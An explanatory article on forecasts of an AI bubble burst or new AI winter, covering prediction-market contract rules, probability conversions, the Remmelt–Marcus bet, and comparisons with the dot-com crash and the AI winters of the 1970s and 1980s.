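# Forecasts of an AI bubble burst or a new AI winter

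## What would count as an AI bubble bursting or an AI winter?

Forecasts of an AI bubble burst or a new AI winter put a probability on the end of the AI boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs Research estimate of nearly $1 trillion of worldwide AI investment in 2026, and about $1.8 trillion in total since 2022. Much of the money comes from the hyperscalers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Capital expenditure, or capex, is their spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips.

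In an AI bubble, AI-related assets trade far above what their future earnings can justify. The bubble bursts when the prices of those assets fall sharply and stay low. The Intellectualist's *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (2026) reports that economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge put the chance that AI stocks were in a bubble in September 2026 at up to 97%, the top of a range of estimates. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reports that in October, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a burst by the end of the year at only 6%. Both figures could be right, because a bubble can last for years, so a high probability of a bubble doesn't imply a high probability of a burst by any given date.

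A drawdown is the percentage drop in price from an earlier peak. A share that falls from $200 to $90 has a drawdown of 55% and must then more than double to return to its peak.

An AI winter lasts longer than a crash and affects more than the stock market. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *AI winter* defines it as a period of reduced funding and interest in AI research and development. The term usually refers to two such periods, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. The entry doesn't specify how large the reduction must be, but Erich Grunewald's *The prospect of an AI winter* sets the threshold at a drawdown of at least 50% in annual global AI investment.

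### Four separate events

People who predict a burst or a winter usually mean one or more of four events: a crash in AI share prices, a fall in total AI investment, a cut in hyperscaler capex, or a capability stall, meaning a long halt or marked slowdown in AI progress. Sceptics often group these events together. *AI Bubble 2027* (2025), from the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, describes the bursting as a series of events in which big technology companies pull away, investment dries up, and AI companies wither because they can neither raise funds nor find customers. This is a coherent account of how a bust might happen, but any of these steps can occur without the others.

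Share prices depend on interest rates and on what investors expect companies to earn years ahead, so they can halve within months while every building plan stays in place. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when South Korea's main share index fell 33%, led by makers of the memory chips that AI systems use. Yet Armani found that leveraged trading in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, stayed quiet all month on the exchange where memory stocks were in turmoil. The price of renting an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, rose from about $1.70 an hour in March to about $2.75 in August.

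Total AI investment includes both venture capital for start-ups and the hyperscalers' spending. Venture funding could collapse while Microsoft and Amazon kept funding construction with profits from their other businesses. A hyperscaler might also cut capex because chips had become cheaper or because it had enough of them, and its shares could rise on the news, since lower spending leaves more cash for shareholders. A global recession could halve AI investment for a year while research slowed only slightly. That would meet Grunewald's threshold, though few people would call it a winter.

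A stall in AI capabilities is the criterion least closely tied to money. Laboratories could spend record sums for little improvement while their existing models kept bringing in revenue. Models could also keep improving through a share crash, because the chips that train them are already in place. A stall is also hard to define precisely enough to settle a forecast. Many entries in *Long list of AI questions*, a collection for forecasters, rely on a "resolution council", a panel that would judge the answer subjectively.

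### How to read a forecast

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. On Polymarket a winning share pays $1, so a share priced at 12 cents implies a 12% chance, according to the guide attached to Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* Traders expect to gain by buying if they think the true chance is higher than the price implies, or by selling if they think it is lower, and the price settles where the two sides balance.

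Private bets convert to probabilities in much the same way. If the person betting on a crash stakes *a* against *b*, the break-even probability is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000, which gives 5/30, or 16.67%. In an earlier public offer, Remmelt put up $3,125 against $25,000 and gave the implied chance as 12.5%, but the correct figure is 11.1%.

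Polymarket's traders use real money. Those on Manifold, another prediction site, use a play currency called mana, so they lose little by betting carelessly, and implausible prices can last longer. Real money can also bias prices, because someone with a large holding of Nvidia shares may knowingly overpay for "yes" on a burst as insurance. On Metaculus, forecasters enter their own estimates instead of trading contracts, and the site combines them into a community estimate.

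A market price is also less reliable when few people trade. CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026) listed 235 traders in Polymarket's contract in mid-June 2026. Its total volume was $2.29 million, but volume counts every trade since the opening, including repeat trades of the same shares. Open interest, the money still at stake, was about $85,000. On Accrue's *AI bubble burst in 2026?*, which tracks the same contract, the best offer to buy was 20.3 cents and the best offer to sell was 24.7 cents. That gap alone made the implied probability uncertain by more than four points. Contracts on whether AI spending pays off trade even less. Armani calculated that by August 2026, traders had exchanged $230 million in contracts on company valuations, compared with $124,000 in contracts on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and margin and Broadcom's AI revenue.

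Distant closing dates distort prices too, because a bet locks up the stake until the end unless the trader sells early. Suppose a "yes" share on a burst within a year trades at 6 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is 2%. A "no" share costs 94 cents and is worth 98 cents on average at the close, a return of about 4.3%. A savings account might pay nearly as much without the risk, so the trader stays out and the price stays at 6 cents. One user of Manifold's *Will there be an AI bubble before 2030?* put the chance at 15% or less when the market showed 65%, but would not leave funds there for five years.

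A quoted price also needs a date and a source. Henrikh (2026), in *Is AI a bubble?*, found that secondary trackers listed the Polymarket contract at 14%, 16%, 24% and 34% in a single week. ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* showed 100% for a burst by the end of 2025, while Polymarket showed 0%. The 50% beside RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025) is the starting value of a draft question, not a forecast.

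### Polymarket's rules

Polymarket opened its question on 19 November 2025. The contract that closes on 31 December 2026 resolves to yes if at least three of these six conditions hold:

- Nvidia's closing share price is 50% below its all-time high.
- SOXX, an exchange-traded fund of semiconductor shares, closes 40% below its all-time high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic, the two leading independent AI developers, declares bankruptcy.
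- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The H100 rental price is $1.00 an hour or less for five consecutive days on an index from the data firm Silicon Data.
- One of five hardware suppliers (TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista Networks or Super Micro) closes 50% below its all-time high.

The list does differ from the ordinary idea of a bubble, and Henrikh calls this difference the "definition gap". But Henrikh overstates it by reading the list as a description of systemic collapse, "three simultaneous catastrophes in one quarter". Three of the six conditions are falls in chip-related shares, which tend to move together. A slump deep enough to halve Nvidia's share price would probably also cause large falls in the SOXX fund and at least one supplier, and the contract could then pay out with no company bankrupt and no data centre cancelled.

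The remaining conditions vary in how clearly they indicate a bust. Bankruptcy is a clear sign of trouble, though it tends to come late. An acquisition of OpenAI would count whether it was a rescue or a purchase by a rich buyer at the height of the boom. H100 rents would have to fall by almost two-thirds from the August price, although that price comes from contracts on a different index. The H100 is also an ageing chip, and its rent could fall just because newer chips do the work better.

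The supplier condition may already have been met when Polymarket opened the question. Shares of Super Micro, which builds servers, were then still well over 50% below their March 2024 peak. If being that far below the peak is enough, one condition was met from the first day and a burst needed only two more. Super Micro's earlier losses do not count if the fall has to happen during the life of the contract. The wording allows either reading, because the conditions are "events" that must "have occurred", but this one is a price that "is down 50%".

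The timing is also ambiguous, because the three events must happen "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe". Henrikh takes this to mean that all three must fall within any single 90-day window. It could also mean the 90 days before the deadline, from 2 October 2026 onwards, in which case a spring crash that had reversed by autumn would not count. Read literally, the phrase might even allow events up to 90 days after the deadline, to the end of March 2027, but that contradicts the first sentence of the rules, which sets the closing date as the limit. If "timeframe" means the contract's whole life, the clause excludes almost nothing.

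Whoever settles the contract decides such questions. At Kalshi, a rival exchange, a staff member with good judgement decides whether an event meets the rules, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Polymarket uses an "optimistic oracle", in which a proposed answer stands unless somebody disputes it. ClearMarket gives these rules a C for clarity because they list several sources of evidence but no way to choose between them if they conflict.

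### Looser questions and narrower ones

Manifold lets any user write a question, and the questions differ widely. *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* resolves to yes if MAGS, a fund that holds the seven large technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven, closes 35% lower within ten trading days. The creator first proposed a smaller fall, but raised the figure after traders objected that a 20% drop would only return prices to their level of three months earlier. One trader still rejected the rule because a bubble may deflate over months, so the rule would miss a slow fall of 50% but count a fast fall that soon reversed. The creator replied that subjective criteria had made the prices of similar questions impossible to interpret. Both are right, since the rule is clear but measures a panic more than a lasting loss of value.

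Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* resolves to yes if three major AI companies stay at least 30% below their peaks for three months, or if venture funding and valuations fall for two quarters. In either case, three major news outlets must also describe the downturn as an AI crash or something equivalent. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* has a much lower bar. It requires a sustained decline of 20% in the Magnificent Seven, or of 15% in the Nasdaq-100 if the press blames AI. The 2030 question requires a consensus among economists that markets "significantly overvalued" AI companies at some point in the decade. It is therefore about whether a bubble existed, and could resolve to yes without a crash. Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* has looser criteria, and its creator warned traders not to be confident about how borderline cases would resolve.

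In an early Metaculus question, *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* (Anthony, 2018), forecasters predicted the level of an index at the end of 2021 instead of answering yes or no. The pooled estimate of 79 forecasters was −0.632, and the result was −0.5. Both figures are index levels, not probabilities of a winter. An index can measure degrees of cooling, but someone still has to choose the value at which a winter begins.

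Other questions leave out share prices. Good Judgment Open's *When will NVIDIA's quarter-over-quarter Data Center revenue decline?* (2025) depends on one line in the company's accounts. That leaves little to dispute, but a 1% dip would count as much as a collapse. The bet between Remmelt and Marcus defines a crash as meeting two out of three conditions: OpenAI's revenue is below $1.6 billion for 2025 or 2026, Anthropic's is below $400 million for either year, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter. Investors could lose most of their money without meeting this definition if customers kept paying.

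### One invented case

Suppose Nvidia's shares fall 55% from their record over several months and stay there. Suppose also that other AI shares hold steady, hyperscaler capex and venture funding stay flat, and new models keep improving. If every question were open at the time, the answers would be as follows.

| Question or definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, three of six conditions | No | One condition holds, or two if Super Micro's old fall counts |
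| Manifold, 35% fall in ten trading days | No | One of seven roughly equal holdings takes about 8% off the fund |
| Manifold, pop before 2028 | No | Only one company is down 30% |
| Manifold, pop in 2026 | Probably no | The seven companies together fall by less than 20% |
| Manifold, economists' consensus | Unclear | Depends on what economists conclude from the fall |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, 30% fall in "relevant equities" | Probably yes | The draft names Nvidia as an example |
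| Good Judgment Open, Nvidia's revenue | Unclear | Flat capex could bring a small dip or none |
| Remmelt and Marcus, revenue failures | No | Customers are still paying |
| *The prospect of an AI winter*, investment down 50% | No | Investment is flat |
| Capability stall | No | Models keep improving |

If the SOXX fund also fell 42% and Broadcom 50%, Polymarket's contract would resolve to yes, subject to the 90-day clause, even with capex and capability unchanged. The pre-2028 question on Manifold would also resolve to yes if a third large AI company had dropped by 30%, the falls lasted three months and three news outlets called it an AI crash.

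### Forecasts with different horizons

An 80% chance over five years and a 20% chance by December are hard to compare until both are on a yearly scale. Let *p* be the probability over the whole period and *r* the risk in each year. If *r* is constant, the chance of getting through *n* years without a burst is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and this must equal 1 − *p*. Solving for *r* gives:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/years)

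An 80% chance over five years is equivalent to a constant annual chance of 1 − 0.2^(1/5), or about 28%. Dividing 80% by five gives 16%, which is too low because a 16% annual chance compounds to only 58% over five years.

Converting prices to yearly risks with the formula can change how they compare. On 23 September 2026 Henrikh recorded 10% for a burst by the end of December and 21% for one by the end of June 2027, and took the doubling to mean that the crowd's view was "not yet" rather than "never". But the June contract had nearly three times as long to run. The yearly risks are about 32% and 26%, so the traders were not expecting the danger to grow after New Year. The conversion adjusts only for time, so it does not make the risk of a share crash comparable with the risk of a 50% fall in investment.

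Constant risk is a strong assumption, since the risk may be concentrated around a date when large debts fall due. Prediction market prices are often too rough to test it. On Manifold, the MAGS question put the chance of a pop at 10% by the end of September 2026, 20% by the end of December and 22% by the end of March 2027. Given no earlier pop, those prices imply a risk of 11% in the last quarter of 2026 and 2.5% in the next quarter. The drop is probably due more to a few small play-money bets than to any view about early 2027.

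## What odds did markets and commentators give, and how have they fared?

### 2023: Eden's winter and Grunewald's reply

A few months after ChatGPT's release, the commentator William Eden predicted a new AI winter in a Twitter thread. Eden's main complaint was reliability. Getting a system from 99% accuracy to 99.99% is much harder than getting it to 99%, and Eden thought that the jobs that can tolerate a 1% error rate don't produce most of the economy's value. Eden also expected the world's computing power to grow by another factor of a hundred at most, which probably wouldn't be enough for AI that transforms the economy. Profits also looked thin, since analysts had told Eden that a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a Google search, in a business where a 10% improvement is a big win.

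Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, replied in late March 2023 and gave a 5% chance of a winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment. Grunewald argued that AI looks less reliable than it is because people watch the newest abilities, which fail often, and take the older ones for granted. GPT-3 had sorted lists of ten digits correctly in at most 2 of 50 attempts, but two years later ChatGPT managed five out of five. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every two years, so cheaper chips alone would close the cost gap with search in three to six years. Grunewald also argued that disappointment need not lead to a winter. Driverless cars had missed their promised dates for years, yet as far as Grunewald could tell, investment in them had hardly fallen.

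Grunewald thought a winter, if it came, would most likely happen because bigger models stopped bringing gains, models never learned to handle situations unlike their training data, or companies ran out of good data. A stall in hardware seemed less worrying. At the end of 2019, one forecasting community gave a 58% chance that Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, would end by 2025. By 2023, Grunewald put the chance at a few per cent at most.

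No winter had arrived by December 2026. Investment has grown instead of halving and the models have kept improving, so Eden's winter is late, if it comes at all. The doubts about profit have held up better. Grunewald expected ChatGPT and similar products to make money within a year or two, but according to the summary on Polymarket's page in August 2026, OpenAI was still expected to make losses through 2028. That doesn't quite refute Grunewald, because a company can profit on each query and still lose money overall if it spends more than those profits on research and construction.

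### 2024: two questions on share prices and an 80% forecast

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 28 people estimated the chance that Nvidia's shares would fall below $250 before the end of 2024. They put it at about 1% whether or not an AI-driven cyberattack happened before 2025. No such attack happened, so Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed one and resolved the other to no. Nvidia's quoted price was well under $250 for the second half of 2024, but only because the company had split each share into ten that June, and the question evidently referred to the price before the split.

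In March 2024, Dumbledores_Army (2024) posted a broader question on the same site, *Will the bubble in the Magnificent Seven pop before 2026?* In late November 2025, its 80 forecasters put the probability at 1%. This was an easy forecast with five weeks left, and no crash came. A Metaculus listing also shows 25% for a crash in the Magnificent Seven before 2027 and 7.2% for Nvidia closing below $100 in 2026, but the listing is undated, so it is unclear how much time remained when those forecasts were made.

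Remmelt, a critic of the AI industry, was far more pessimistic. In August 2024 he gave at least an 80% chance that within five years AI investment would fall substantially, AI shares would crash, and both would stay down for at least three months. He argued that the industry could not keep spending more than $600 billion a year while revenue was small and the major laboratories made no profit.

Remmelt later raised his estimate to 90%, then cut it to 40% around the end of 2024 because he had underestimated how much influence technology leaders would gain over the US government through Trump's election. He then raised it to 50%, partly because Microsoft cancelled data-centre deals, to 60% when OpenAI had, in his view, failed to build anything worth calling GPT-5, and to 70% after spending two hours listing the factors on each side. An estimate that changes this much with the news is rough.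 He also noted that a crash might now start from a much higher level of investment, so a "large reduction" could still leave spending above what it was when he made the forecast.

### The bet between Remmelt and Marcus

By about the middle of 2025, Remmelt had found someone to bet against. He staked $5,000 against $25,000 that at least two of three revenue figures would fall below set levels by the end of 2026. Remmelt and Marcus both published their beliefs: Remmelt put his chance of winning at roughly a quarter, and Marcus put it at about 4%. The break-even point of one in six lies between the two, so each expected to gain:

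- Remmelt: 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500
- Marcus: 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800

Remmelt and Marcus can't both be right, since whatever one wins the other loses. If the true chance of a crash is *p*, Remmelt's average gain is $30,000*p* − $5,000, and Marcus's is $5,000 − $30,000*p*.

Marcus thought that AI products had found paying customers and would keep improving gradually. He thought that if he lost, it would probably be because of an accident such as fraud or internal turmoil at one of the companies. But one company's collapse would meet only one of the three conditions, so by this reasoning even 4% was too high.

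Marcus has all but won the bet against Remmelt, because revenues have stayed far above the thresholds. OpenAI took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, according to Polymarket's summary, and the threshold was $1.6 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had to drop below $8.5 billion in a quarter, but Henrikh gives $89.0 billion for the quarter that the company reported in August 2026. For Remmelt to win, at least one of those two figures would have to be about 90% lower, whatever happened to Anthropic.

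The bet's terms also fitted Remmelt's view badly. He thought a crash was most likely to hit investment, and that subscription revenue could mostly survive it. In that case OpenAI and Anthropic would both stay above their thresholds, and he would lose the bet even if Nvidia's sales collapsed. A one-in-four chance was a high estimate for the kind of crash he considered less plausible. Still, he regarded the bet partly as a hedge, since he planned to spend any winnings on organising communities against weakened AI companies.

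### Manifold's longer questions

Forecasts for longer periods differ just as widely. In an online discussion in November 2025, one participant gave a 90% chance that the US AI industry was in a bubble that would pop before 2031. Another gave a 30% or 35% chance, and thought a bubble would pop only if AI didn't greatly speed up its own development and useful products were too late or too few to keep the investment going.

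In January 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 75% chance that economists will agree by 2030 that markets significantly overvalued AI companies. By April the odds had dropped to 65%, while the number of traders had risen from 89 to 91. A few play-money trades could account for the whole change. Manifold's question on whether the AI bubble will pop before 2028 stood at 39% in April, equivalent to a yearly risk of about 25%, but it had only 33 traders.

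Manifold's *Will an AI bubble pop cause the next depression?* stood at 44% in May 2026, with 35 traders. The question has no firm deadline, because its creator will keep it open until the next depression is clearly established. The 44% is therefore close to the probability that, if a depression ever comes, overvalued AI shares will be a significant cause, not the probability of a depression itself. This is why it can be higher than the odds of a pop before 2028.

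All of these questions are still open.

### Polymarket's contracts

Polymarket's question had two earlier deadlines, at the end of December 2025 and the end of March 2026, and both passed without a burst. One tracker showed 100% for a burst by the end of 2025, but Accrue's *AI Industry Downturn by December 31, 2025?* lists that contract as resolved, with "yes" worth nothing and "no" worth 100 cents. The same page gives the last trade as 100 cents, so the tracker probably showed the price of a "no" share as the chance of a burst.

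The odds on the contract for the end of 2026 have fallen steadily. CryptoSlate recorded 20.4% on 16 June, Polymarket's page showed 12% in August, and Henrikh found 10% on 23 September. Polymarket posted a figure of 6% on X on 10 October, in a message that 24/7 Wall St. reproduces.

The contract lost 14 points between 16 June and 10 October, mostly because less time remained before it expired. If traders' view of the daily risk had not changed, the price would still have fallen to about 9%, so only about three of those points reflect greater confidence in AI.

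The contract's price implied lower odds of a burst in August than in June, even though South Korea's share index crashed in between. The contract's conditions don't mention Korean memory-chip makers, so their losses could affect it only by lowering the prices of the shares it does count.

### Autumn 2026

Polymarket's 6% came before November's sell-off in AI shares, so it doesn't show how traders reacted to the sell-off. A Kalshi contract gives some idea of how quickly the mood changed. EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026) reports that on 13 October, Kalshi's traders gave a 72% chance that the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, would pass 8,000 before the end of the year. By 20 November they gave 6%. The index would have to reach a new high within a few weeks, which an ordinary dip could prevent, so the low odds don't imply that a burst is likely.

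The 97% estimate from the Cambridge and London Business School economists became public in the same weeks. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how the economists trained a language model to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculation. Of about 796,000 articles, some 468,000 substantively discussed financial markets. The economists then used the scores in three statistical models to estimate the probability of a bubble.

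The index stood at 94% before the dot-com crash, and the press wrote a lot about that bubble too. This weakens a popular argument that a widely discussed bubble can't surprise the market. But the economists also found that financial writers often warn of bubbles that never materialise, which they call "crying wolf". Wilkins suggests that the AI bubble may now be bursting, but the index doesn't measure that.

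The table lists the forecasts that came with a probability.

| Date of estimate | Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Grunewald | Annual global AI investment falls by half | 2030 | 5% | Open |
| Before 2025 | Metaculus | Nvidia below $250 | End of 2024 | 1% | No |
| August 2024 | Remmelt | Large fall in AI investment and share crash, both lasting three months | August 2029 | 80% or more, later between 40% and 90% | Open |
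| Mid-2025 | Remmelt and Marcus | Two of three revenue failures | End of 2026 | 25% (Remmelt), 4% (Marcus) | Almost certainly no |
| November 2025 | Two participants in an online discussion | US AI bubble pops | End of 2030 | 90% and 30–35% | Open |
| November 2025 | Forecasters on Dumbledores_Army's question | Magnificent Seven bubble pops | End of 2025 | 1% | No crash |
| January and April 2026 | Manifold | Economists agree that AI companies were overvalued | 2030 | 75%, then 65% | Open |
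| April 2026 | Manifold | AI bubble pops | End of 2027 | 39% | Open |
| May 2026 | Manifold | AI bubble helps cause the next depression | None fixed | 44% | Open |
| June to October 2026 | Polymarket | Three of six conditions | End of 2026 | 20%, falling to 6% | Open |
| September 2026 | Polymarket | Three of six conditions | June 2027 | 21% | Open |

### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasts of an early collapse in revenue have failed, but a failed bet is weak evidence about whose probability was better. Marcus gave "no crash" a 96% chance and Remmelt gave it 75%, so if no crash comes, an observer who initially trusted them equally should raise their trust in Marcus from 50% to 0.96/(0.96 + 0.75), or about 56%. The size of the miss is better evidence, since revenues of eight and ten times the thresholds suggest that a collapse was never close.

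Remmelt's five-year forecast has held up better than the bet. If the risk is constant, an 80% chance of a crash within five years still leaves a 48% chance of no crash between August 2024 and December 2026, so the lack of one so far is not surprising. Grunewald's 5% forecast fits the record better, but a 15% forecast would fit nearly as well.

Low odds over short periods are the hardest to check. Someone who answers 0% to every question about a crash will look perfect until the first one happens. Even if the true chance were 5% each time, 13 independent questions would have about an even chance of all ending in "no". Hit rates alone don't show whether the odds were accurate either. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November* that Polymarket's traders got Nvidia's direction right nearly 79% of the time across hundreds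 of markets before they missed the fall in October. That record would be excellent if they had typically been 60% sure, but poor if they had been 95% sure.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score because many of their target dates have passed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey answers with results at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They underestimated the score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points, and none of these results looks like a stall in capabilities.

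One forecaster who reviewed their own predictions for 2025 found them somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI revenue. One person's record is weak evidence, but Remmelt was also too pessimistic in the bet. The revenue error is less informative about share prices, because investors may have paid for faster growth than the companies achieved.

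## What do the dot-com crash and the earlier AI winters imply?

### The dot-com crash

Investors in the late 1990s also paid for faster growth than companies achieved. The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index heavy in technology companies, rose 322% between 1997 and its peak in March 2000, then fell 78% by October 2002. The Intellectualist puts the loss in market value at about $5 trillion. The index didn't close above its old record until April 2015.

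The damage was especially bad in telecommunications, where companies had borrowed heavily to build networks. WorldCom, a large US carrier, spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, found that it was doubling roughly once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at WorldCom's rate but only eightfold at Odlyzko's. Rival carriers laid fibre-optic cable for the same customers, while better optical equipment let each strand carry more data. Most of the new fibre lay unused, the price of capacity collapsed, and many carriers could not repay their debts. Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

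Equipment makers had kept orders high by lending customers the money to buy their products. The supplier recorded revenue from each sale at once, even though it had supplied the cash itself. Lucent, then the largest US maker of telephone equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to the carrier Winstar. When Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent.

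Cisco, which made the routers that direct internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000, when it was valued at more than 100 times its annual earnings. When orders fell sharply, it wrote off about $2.2 billion of unsold stock, and its shares lost nearly 90% of their value. Customers still needed routers, and Cisco roughly tripled its revenue over the next 25 years. But investors had overpaid so much at the peak that the shares didn't close above their 2000 record until December 2025.

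Earlier buyers did much better. According to *How to spot a bubble bursting*, the Nasdaq rose nearly 12-fold in the five years to March 2000, and at the bottom of the crash it was still at twice its early 1995 level. Those multiples fit the Nasdaq-100, which covers the exchange's largest companies, better than the Nasdaq Composite. During the rise, the index fell by more than 10% at least a dozen times and recovered each time, so a fall of that size was not a reliable sign that the boom was over.

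### How well the comparison fits

Like the dot-com boom, the AI boom is driven by a few companies. *What if the AI bubble bursts*, in The Economist, attributes 55% of a $21 trillion rise in the value of US shares since ChatGPT's release to ten firms. Their share is more than $11 trillion, over twice the loss in the dot-com crash before adjusting for inflation. In late 2025 the five largest companies made up 30% of the S&P 500, the highest concentration in half a century. Chipmakers also finance some of their customers, as Lucent did during the dot-com boom.

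Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, said in early 2025 that the market was at a point very similar to 1998 or 1999. The Nasdaq more than doubled between the start of 1998 and its peak, so even if Dalio was right, the comparison was not a reason to sell at once. In October 2025, Julien Garran of the research firm MacroStrategy Partnership called the AI boom a bubble 17 times the size of the dot-com one. But his figure is an estimate of how much capital cheap borrowing has misdirected across the whole economy, including property and venture capital as well as AI, so it doesn't show that AI shares are 17 times as overpriced as dot-com shares were.

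Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan reject the comparison. Peter Oppenheimer, Goldman's chief equity strategist, argued that profits had grown along with share prices and that the large AI companies' price-to-earnings ratios were well below dot-com levels. JPMorgan tested the boom against five signs of a bubble in December 2025 and concluded that investment was tied to actual revenue from businesses. Both banks earn fees when technology companies raise money, but their profit figures are easy to check. WorldCom's rivals borrowed to buy equipment, while Nvidia's biggest customers in 2025 were among the most profitable companies in the world and paid mostly from their own cash flow. That difference shrank in 2026 as the hyperscalers borrowed more.

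Much of the disagreement comes from which earnings each side uses. In 2025 the US market's Shiller ratio, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, passed 40 for the first time since the dot-com crash. Goldman's ratios use the earnings analysts expect over the next year. A company whose profits have just quadrupled looks expensive on the Shiller ratio and cheap on Goldman's. Which ratio is the better guide depends on whether the new profits last.

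*Nvidia's stock selloff* (Zaidi, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares traded at 12.1 times expected earnings on 11 November 2026, the lowest ratio since October 2012. Cisco at its peak was more than eight times as expensive relative to earnings. Nvidia's ratio is hard to reconcile with the economist Gary Smith's view, in Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, that no plausible income could justify the prices of most AI shares. Smith may still be right about companies that make no profit. Nvidia's earnings also depend on capital spending that its customers can cut, and if earnings halved while the share price stayed the same, the ratio would double to about 24. A low ratio can therefore mean either that a share is cheap or that investors already expect profits to fall.

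The Wall Street Journal estimated in September 2026 that AI investment came to 3.6% of US GDP, compared with 2.2% for the railways of the 1800s and 1.1% for the internet build-out of 1996 to 2003. The internet period includes the years of low spending after the crash, so its peak share was probably higher. A larger share means a larger loss if the spending proves wasteful, but it doesn't make waste more likely. AI chips also lose much of their value within a few years, whereas unused fibre from 2001 was still good a decade later, when video services needed it.

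### The earlier AI winters

The first AI winter began when public funders lost patience with research, whereas the dot-com crash was a collapse in share prices. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. It handled 49 selected sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and newspapers hailed it as a breakthrough. The US government paid for more research, but in 1966 an expert committee called ALPAC reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The National Research Council, which had set up the committee, ended its support after spending about $20 million.

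In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for its public funders in 1973. His main technical objection was "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities that a program must search. With ten options at each step, five steps give 100,000 combinations and ten steps give 10 billion, so a method that solves a toy problem can fail on a real one. After the report, substantial AI research continued at only a few British universities. Large-scale research resumed only in 1983, when the government launched a £350 million computing programme called Alvey.

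The US military's research agency, DARPA, was also losing patience. A 1969 law required it to fund work with a clear military purpose, and in 1974 it cancelled a speech-recognition contract worth $3 million a year at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA had wanted a system that pilots could talk to, but the system it got understood English only if the words came in a particular order. The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed a spiral of exaggeration, in which researchers who had missed their targets felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more.

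The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter. He cites membership of the main US society for AI researchers, which grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. These figures measure membership rather than funding, so they don't contradict the grant cuts at the largest laboratories, but they suggest that most of the field carried on without those grants.

The next AI winter started in the commercial market. In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One of them, XCON, saved the computer maker Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million over six years, and by 1985 companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. In 1984 the researchers Roger Schank and John McDermott warned that pessimism could spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, until serious research stopped. Many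 expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers built for the programming language Lisp. In 1987, cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same software, and the Lisp-machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year. Expert systems also proved expensive to update and failed on unusual inputs. In 1988 the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative stopped new spending on AI.

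In both winters, results fell far short of promises. This is less true now, because AI companies have billions of dollars in revenue and, on several tests, models progressed faster in 2025 than forecasters expected. Today's shortfall is in customers' gains from the technology. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* attributes much of the gloom of autumn 2025 to an MIT study claiming that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on their AI spending. In a survey that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026, about 90% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity. Firms answered both surveys before the current models existed, and new technologies often take years to raise productivity. Still, customers who see no return eventually stop paying, as buyers of expert systems did.

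A few public officials can no longer end most AI research by refusing to renew grants. The money now comes from companies, their shareholders and their lenders, and many of them would have to withdraw at about the same time to have the same effect. But there are only a few hyperscalers, they watch one another closely, and their shareholders can withdraw support faster than a government committee can complete a review. Lisp machines may offer a more useful warning. They became obsolete when cheaper machines could do the same work, and something similar could happen to Nvidia's chips even if demand for AI kept growing.

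### Nvidia's earlier falls

Share prices give a longer record than AI winters do. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 50% five times between their listing in January 1999 and the end of 2022.

| Period | Fall in closing price | Main background |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | More than 60% | Dot-com crash |
| 2002 | About 90% | Later stages of the same crash |
| 2007–08 | About 85% | Global financial crisis |
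| 2018 | 56% | Slump in demand from cryptocurrency miners |
| 2021–22 | 66% | Rising interest rates, weak demand for gaming chips |

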